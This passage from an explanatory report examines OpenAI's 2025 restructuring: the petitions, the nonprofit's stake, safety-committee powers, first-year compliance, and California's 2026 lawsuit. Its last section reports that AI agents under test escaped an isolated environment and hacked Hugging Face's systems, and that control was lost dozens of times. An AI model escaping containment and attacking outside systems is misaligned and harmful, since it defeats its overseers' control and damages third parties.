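They denied that the nonprofit was contemplating a "conversion" to a for-profit entity. In a narrow sense this was also true of the December plan, because only the company beneath the nonprofit would have changed its legal form. They also denied that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control. That was correct by 15 May, but the coalition had filed its petition on 9 April, when OpenAI's published plan called for the PBC to run and control the business.

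The lawyers also used the new plan to reject the remedies. They argued that Bonta could not usefully block a restructuring that OpenAI had dropped, and had no reason to put a price on control that the nonprofit was keeping. They dismissed Musk's $97.4 billion bid as irrelevant for the same reason, and also as a sham. When Bonta's office refused to join Musk's lawsuit in April, it said he appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes, according to *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

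The lawyers also argued that even if all the nonprofit's assets were in a charitable trust, those assets were now mainly equity in the capped-profit company, and nobody had diverted that equity to a private purpose. They wrote that the 2019 transfer had not diverted assets either, because the nonprofit received an independently valued stake in return. This distinguished OpenAI from the defendants in the coalition's cases, one of which concerned a nonprofit accused of giving assets to its members for nothing.

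If the 2019 price was fair, this is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI gave assets away. But the lawyers did not state the price, name the appraiser or say how large the nonprofit's stake had become. The coalition had complained about this lack of information and had asked whether later deals diluted the stake on fair terms. It had also claimed that California law required OpenAI to report the 2019 transfer to the attorney general. The lawyers replied that OpenAI had done so, citing a November 2020 filing, made twenty months after the company was created.

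On tax, the lawyers argued that a charity may pursue its mission through a business that also benefits investors and employees, as long as the charity keeps control. Their example was the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the for-profit maker of Firefox. But the foundation owns that company outright and does not share its profits with outside investors. The coalition objected to OpenAI's profit-sharing terms, which the lawyers did not discuss. They also pointed out that Bonta's office considered tax status a matter for the Internal Revenue Service, which made this the petition's least promising argument before a state official.

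Finally, the lawyers argued that the health-care cases did not apply to OpenAI because those cases relied on the state's health-facility statute, which does not cover it. But according to the coalition's January letter, the Blue Cross transfer took place in 1993 and the conversion law dates from 1996, so the statute cannot explain how that case began. Still, the agency that regulated health plans had also put pressure on Blue Cross, and AI companies had no comparable regulator.

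In its reply, OpenAI offered to cooperate. It had set up a commission to advise on the nonprofit's charitable work and had asked every petitioner for suggestions. Robert Ross, a member of the commission, had led The California Endowment. The coalition continued its campaign, meeting Bonta in May and sending another letter that summer, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Coalition Challenges OpenAI's Nonprofit Governance*.

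### What the nonprofit received

The nonprofit's promised stake grew considerably during 2025. In January, the Financial Times reported that the stake might be worth about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explained that whether this was a large share depends on which valuation of OpenAI is used.

| Date | Nonprofit's stake | Valuation of OpenAI | Share |
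|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, reported | $30 billion | $157 billion (October 2024 round) | 19% |
| January 2025, reported | $30 billion | $340 billion (round under discussion) | 9% |
| September 2025, announced | Over $100 billion | About $500 billion | Over 20% |
| October 2025, final | About $130 billion | About $500 billion | 26%, plus a warrant |

The final stake exceeded the $97.4 billion minimum in the petition, although OpenAI's valuation had risen by two-thirds since April and the nonprofit had kept a form of control. The stake went to OpenAI's own nonprofit, so it did not meet the coalition's demand for independent management.

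The warrant gives the nonprofit a right to receive more shares later, but only if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which requires average growth of about 16.6% a year. At that price, if OpenAI had issued no new shares in the meantime, the company would be worth about $5 trillion and the nonprofit's existing 26% about $1.3 trillion. The warrant therefore adds to the nonprofit's wealth only if OpenAI achieves the kind of extreme success for which it had designed the profit cap. Not For Private Gain worried that the warrant would also give the nonprofit a financial reason to favor speed when the public needed caution.

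It is unclear whether the nonprofit gained or lost from the exchange, because the old and new arrangements pay out in different circumstances. Reuters had put the nonprofit's earlier stake at about 2% in 2023, so 26% is far better if OpenAI is moderately successful. But the nonprofit had also owned all profits above the caps. If, hypothetically, the caps added up to $1 trillion and OpenAI eventually produced $3 trillion in returns, the nonprofit would have received about $2 trillion under the old arrangement, compared with $780 billion from a 26% stake. Leaving the warrant aside, the old arrangement is better once total returns pass about 1.35 times the sum of the caps.

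OpenAI has disclosed neither that sum nor the number of shares the warrant would provide, so outsiders cannot calculate whether the nonprofit gained or lost overall. They would also need to estimate how likely such enormous returns are. The restructuring itself may affect the total. If OpenAI was right that investors would not finance a capped company, the nonprofit could be better off with a smaller share of a larger business.

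In September 2025, when OpenAI announced the $100 billion figure, Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* proposed pricing the cap by estimating what OpenAI would be worth with it still in place and subtracting that from $500 billion. Weissman argued that the nonprofit should receive at least the difference, which he thought might well exceed $100 billion. This is a reasonable starting point, though it requires valuing a company that no longer exists in that form. Public Citizen still wanted the attorneys general to reject the plan or, failing that, to direct the payment to independent charities.

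Bonta's promise not to object depended on the nonprofit board's approval, so the charity's protection against a bad price relied partly on directors whose independence the campaigners disputed. Jennings's office had at least hired its own financial adviser.

### The 2026 letters and the Musk trial

Bonta's promise not to object would also no longer hold if his office found that OpenAI had given it inaccurate or incomplete information. That condition became important in the spring of 2026, when Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a press release dated 6 May, announced that EyesOnOpenAI had asked Bonta to revisit the agreement. Orson Aguilar, the head of LatinoProsperity, said the evidence increasingly suggested that OpenAI had "withheld important facts" when seeking the agreement.

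The coalition argued that the trial evidence showed OpenAI's leaders had judged possible structures by what they would personally gain, and that it showed a lack of accounting for the nonprofit's assets. The coalition also thought that text messages in evidence between Altman and two Microsoft executives, Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott, raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board. OpenAI's lawyers had told Bonta in 2025 that Microsoft had never controlled OpenAI and held no seat on the nonprofit's board.

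This time the coalition asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation before OpenAI's initial public offering, to make sure the nonprofit received what it was owed, and to check whether the OpenAI Foundation's governance protected it from conflicts of interest. It did not ask for the assets to leave the Foundation immediately. The timing mattered because public investors would buy shares assuming the existing division of ownership was final. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, a coalition member, called the unresolved questions a "potential liability" for those investors.

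Musk lost his lawsuit claiming that OpenAI had taken his money and then abandoned its nonprofit mission. The jury decided that he had waited too long to sue, Lia Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* for The Sacramento Bee. Because the verdict rested on timing, it did not settle whether OpenAI had misused charitable assets. But it removed an obstacle to the public share sale, which made the coalition's request for an earlier valuation more urgent.

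The coalition wrote to Bonta again the following week, this time about OpenAI's agreement to buy computing hardware and infrastructure from the chip company Cerebras Systems. Cerebras listed Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, an OpenAI director, among its investors. The coalition called this "evidence of self-dealing" and argued that the holdings triggered OpenAI's disclosure policy and section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which sets procedures for approving a charity's transactions when a director has a material financial interest in them.

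The four holdings differ in significance. Sutskever had announced his departure from OpenAI in 2024, while D'Angelo was among the directors whom OpenAI's lawyers had described to Bonta as independent. A director's investment in a supplier is not unlawful in itself. The case would depend on whether the investors disclosed their interests, whether they took part in the decision, whether OpenAI paid a fair price, and whether section 5233 covers a contract made by the business of a Delaware charity. The coalition asked Bonta to obtain the relevant documents, find out whether OpenAI had withheld details of the contract from his office, and confirm that OpenAI's structure still provided enough oversight of its executives. Russell's article included no response from Bonta or OpenAI.

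## How the October 2025 conditions answered the demands on control and safety

The October 2025 conditions went further than OpenAI's May plan, mostly on safety, but stopped short of what Not For Private Gain asked for. In the table, CA and DE mark paragraph numbers in California's memorandum and Delaware's Statement of No Objection.

| Demand | December 2024 plan | OpenAI's position in May 2025 | Final term, October 2025 |
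|---|---|---|---|
| The mission ranks above profit | Directors balance the two | Directors balance the two | Only the mission counts on safety and security; elsewhere directors balance (CA 8, DE 6) |
| The nonprofit controls the PBC's board | No | The nonprofit appoints directors and can remove them | The nonprofit alone appoints directors; it can remove them, and so can a two-thirds shareholder vote (CA 2, DE 1) |
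| The attorneys general can enforce the mission | Almost no power over the PBC | No new powers announced | Power over how the nonprofit uses its control, plus meetings and notice (CA 18–20, DE 16–18) |
| Independent directors form a majority | No commitment | No commitment announced | Yes, but the PBC's board decides who is independent (CA 15, DE 13) |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No by default | No by default | No term |
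| OpenAI keeps the stop-and-assist commitment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The PBC publishes the Charter (CA 4, DE 3) |
| The nonprofit receives a fair stake | $30 billion, reported | Large, but no figure | About $130 billion (26%), plus a warrant |

### Safety decisions

Under paragraph 8 of California's memorandum, the PBC's certificate of incorporation must require directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This is stricter than the balancing that OpenAI (2025) had described to Bonta in May. For example, a director deciding whether to hold back a profitable model for more safety tests may not consider the lost revenue.

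The first remedy Not For Private Gain requested on 12 May was this duty, but covering every decision the directors make. Its November 2025 statement regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying, where commercial interests can also conflict with the mission. Other decisions are hard to classify. The computing budget, for example, affects both how fast OpenAI can train its next model and how much its safety researchers can do. The memorandum partly settles this by treating everything the SSC's members do in that role as a safety matter, so the rule would cover more decisions if the committee took up more questions.

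The SSC stays with the nonprofit. Under paragraph 9, the PBC must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. Paragraph 11 confirms that the committee can require safety measures or halt a model's release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot be a PBC director, but may attend all PBC board meetings and receives the information directors regularly get. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, remained chair.

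The committee already had most of these powers. The memorandum describes the power to halt releases as one the committee "has and will continue to have". It defines the committee's authority by reference to a board resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain assessed the deal. The main gain was protection against later cuts to that authority, because OpenAI must now give Bonta's office advance notice of any material change to it.

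### Control of the PBC's board

Paragraph 2 gives the nonprofit's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint PBC directors. The board can also remove them, but paragraph 2 does not call this power "sole", and the PBC's certificate lets shareholders remove directors too. Removal by shareholders takes a two-thirds vote, as Not For Private Gain explained, and the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the directors in any twelve months.

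Such a vote would be hard to win at first. If every common share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26% against the removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. If new share issues reduced the nonprofit's stake to 20%, the figure would fall to about 83%. Investors could not choose the replacement, but the threat of removal might make a director more attentive to their interests.

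Paragraph 7 confirms the nonprofit's vetoes over a sale or a change of mission, which OpenAI's lawyers had described in May, and adds others, including one over issuing new shares that vote on directors. The nonprofit keeps these vetoes only while it holds its Class N shares, and its board may decide to give those shares up. The attorney general would presumably receive 21 days' notice of that decision, since it would change who controls the PBC, but the memorandum gives the attorney general no power to block it.

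The value of these powers depends on who holds them. In November 2025, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. The campaigners had wanted an independent body to supervise the company, but OpenAI agreed only that, within a year, a second director would serve solely on the nonprofit's board.

Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious directors could consistently keep the two roles apart. If most of them put the PBC first, it said, the power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless" as a form of nonprofit control and would mainly strengthen the directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The memorandum's main safeguard, in paragraph 21, is annual training on the directors' separate duties, given by the PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

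### What the attorneys general can enforce

Because the nonprofit keeps some control, the attorneys general can challenge how it uses that control. According to Not For Private Gain, they could in principle intervene if the nonprofit's directors failed to remove PBC directors who were undermining the mission, or if the SSC allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

Bonta's office can also enforce the memorandum. Under paragraph 24, disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet with the office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit board's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. If OpenAI gives notice of a major change, such as a change of control, Bonta may hire experts to review it at the nonprofit's expense. The PBC must also publish a report on its progress toward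 the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law does not require of other PBCs.

Not For Private Gain thought the attorneys general had a narrower legal role than before the restructuring, when the nonprofit managed the whole business. But it expected them to be more active in practice, because the agreements commit them to regular contact with OpenAI.

Some terms would be hard to enforce. In paragraph 12, for example, OpenAI promises to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", with no standard for judging those measures. By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm they said ChatGPT had done to children and adults (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

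### AGI and the Charter

The nonprofit got no right to govern AGI beyond its powers over safety decisions and PBC directors. OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft had excluded AGI, which left OpenAI free not to commercialize it, but a new agreement removed that exclusion. Not For Private Gain called this "a poignant loss", but accepted that nonprofit governance of AGI might be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public.

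The campaigners got a weaker version of what they wanted on the Charter. Paragraph 4 requires the PBC to publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The stop-and-assist commitment therefore remains OpenAI's stated policy. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

However, the PBC's certificate of incorporation does not include the Charter, and Not For Private Gain argued that the Charter would legally bind the company only if it did. An attorney general could still claim that the PBC had broken its agreement with the state if it ignored its published principles. That would be a hard case to win, because the only act paragraph 4 plainly requires is publication, and OpenAI has not explained how it would decide that a rival was close enough to AGI.

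### Opposed verdicts on the deal

Hedley, Whitmer, Dong and Calvin, four of the five campaigners who wrote the May letter, signed the November assessment. They called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December plan, mainly because of the new rule for safety decisions and the SSC's power to halt releases. They also found it "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". In their view, OpenAI could still ensure that AGI was safe and benefited everyone, but it had lost some of the safeguards that stopped it from doing otherwise.

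Public Citizen rejected the deal as "impermissible" and called the nonprofit's control "illusory". In its September letter to the attorneys general, it had argued that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, even though the nonprofit formally controlled it. This objection is serious because the nonprofit had broader powers before the restructuring than it has now. If its board did not use those powers to restrain the business, it may not do so with narrower ones.

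The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Not For Private Gain compared the final terms with a plan that would have ended nonprofit control, while Public Citizen judged the board by its conduct. Not For Private Gain also thought the legal terms might matter less than how OpenAI carried them out.

According to the California Department of Justice, Bonta defended the agreement as a set of concessions that would keep charitable assets in use for their intended purpose and prioritize safety. Jennings said OpenAI had accepted a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security", and the text supports her. Her office, the Delaware Department of Justice, went further in its announcement, promising "ongoing primacy" for the nonprofit's "public safety mission" throughout OpenAI. That is accurate for decisions the directors treat as safety matters, but the mission also concerns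 who benefits from AGI, and profit can still compete with the mission on that question.

OpenAI emphasized what the nonprofit would own. It said the nonprofit was positioned to be "the single largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success", and announced $25 billion for work on health and on technical ways to make society more resilient to AI, without giving a timetable for spending it. The announcement responded to critics who feared that the charity would be underpaid, but a well-funded charity can still have little influence over the company.

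### The first year of compliance

Not For Private Gain named five signs that OpenAI was taking the new structure seriously: directors who managed their dual loyalties, a new nonprofit director with relevant expertise, an independent chief executive for the nonprofit, proper resources for the Safety and Security Committee, and more public information. A year after the deal, EyesOnOpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI Report Card* that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, "but not the intent".

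OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who had advised the US government, to the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026. He does not sit on the PBC's board, so his appointment gave the nonprofit two directors who served only on its board, about seven weeks before the deadline. Delaware's condition required two, according to the summary from Jennings's office. Paragraph 14 of California's version requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean that someone already on both boards in October 2025 had to leave the PBC's. Neither attorney general appears to have read it that way.

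EyesOnOpenAI suggested that Christiano's appointment was a public relations move, because it followed an outcry over OpenAI's safety record. But OpenAI had to find a second director by late October anyway, so the timing is weak evidence of its motive. Christiano also has the kind of expertise that Not For Private Gain had hoped for. The coalition's stronger complaint was that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still served on both boards. They included two financial executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, whom OpenAI had added to both boards in July.

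The memorandum allows that overlap, so whether OpenAI's commitments on board membership protect the nonprofit well enough matters more than whether OpenAI kept them. The coalition had already raised the question of their adequacy with Bonta in the May 2026 letter that the Economic Security Project announced.

The report card is less reliable on safety. EyesOnOpenAI wrote that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to "properly staff and resource" the Safety and Security Committee, but paragraphs 9 to 11, which cover the committee's authority, its chair and the chair's access to information, contain no such requirement. Not For Private Gain had recommended full-time staff and outside experts for the committee, arguing that part-time directors could not effectively oversee a company with thousands of employees. That recommendation came within weeks of the deal, so it is not evidence that OpenAI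 later neglected the committee.

The closest term is paragraph 13, which requires the public benefit corporation to give the nonprofit the staff, technology and other support it reasonably requests, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The nonprofit could therefore require the corporation to provide staff for the Safety and Security Committee. If the committee lacks staff, the nonprofit's directors share the responsibility, and an attorney general could ask whether they had met their duty of care.

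EyesOnOpenAI also wrote that OpenAI had dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. In a more detailed account, it spread these closures over "roughly two years". OpenAI disbanded the first two teams in 2024, before the deal, so at most two of the closures fall in the first year of compliance. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to keep any particular team, though closing one that tests dangerous capabilities could leave the SSC with less information.

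The coalition also charged that OpenAI had "quietly dropped" explicit references to safety from its mission. The legally important wording is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and paragraph 3 of the memorandum kept that wording as the nonprofit's mission at the time of the restructuring. On the day the deal closed, the Delaware Department of Justice described that mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. Shortening the mission statement elsewhere would not have changed the nonprofit's legal purpose.

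Removing safety from the nonprofit's certificate would be more serious. The PBC's mission has to be identical to the nonprofit's, so OpenAI would also need to amend the PBC's certificate, which requires 21 days' notice to Bonta. The directors would still have to put the mission before profit in safety decisions, but that mission would be less explicit.

### California's lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta's office opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, as the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

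In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleged that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. He blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

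Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to ordinary businesses as well as charities. He did not mention the memorandum in the complaint's opening paragraphs, which set out the case. A breach of the memorandum could still become relevant, because the unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices in general. That law also offers remedies that the memorandum lacks. Bonta asked for court orders, repayment of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

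The allegations raise doubts about how well the 2025 conditions work. Paragraph 18 promises Bonta's office "timely information" about OpenAI's operations in connection with its regular meetings with the company. Yet he had to use subpoenas to investigate the incidents, and he complained that OpenAI had answered them with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, the meetings did not give his office the detailed knowledge it needed of OpenAI's safety problems.

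The incident also exposed a limit to the SSC's best-known power, the power to halt releases, which could not have prevented the attack because the models were experimental. The committee's authority extends to the safety of model development, which would include testing, but it can act only on problems that someone reports. According to Bonta, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of the agents when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack.

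OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He told Boone that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He said the company would continue to work "constructively" with Bonta's office.

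Some evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators such as the nonprofit METR have testified to Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. Public Citizen had also stopped treating the danger as specific to OpenAI. Four days before Bonta sued, it joined three other groups in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business alongside OpenAI. Whitmer, who had written Encode's brief in Musk's case, is one of the lawyers on the complaint. But Pusateri's comparison with other labs does not rebut Bonta's charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI knew about its own models and what it told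 the public.
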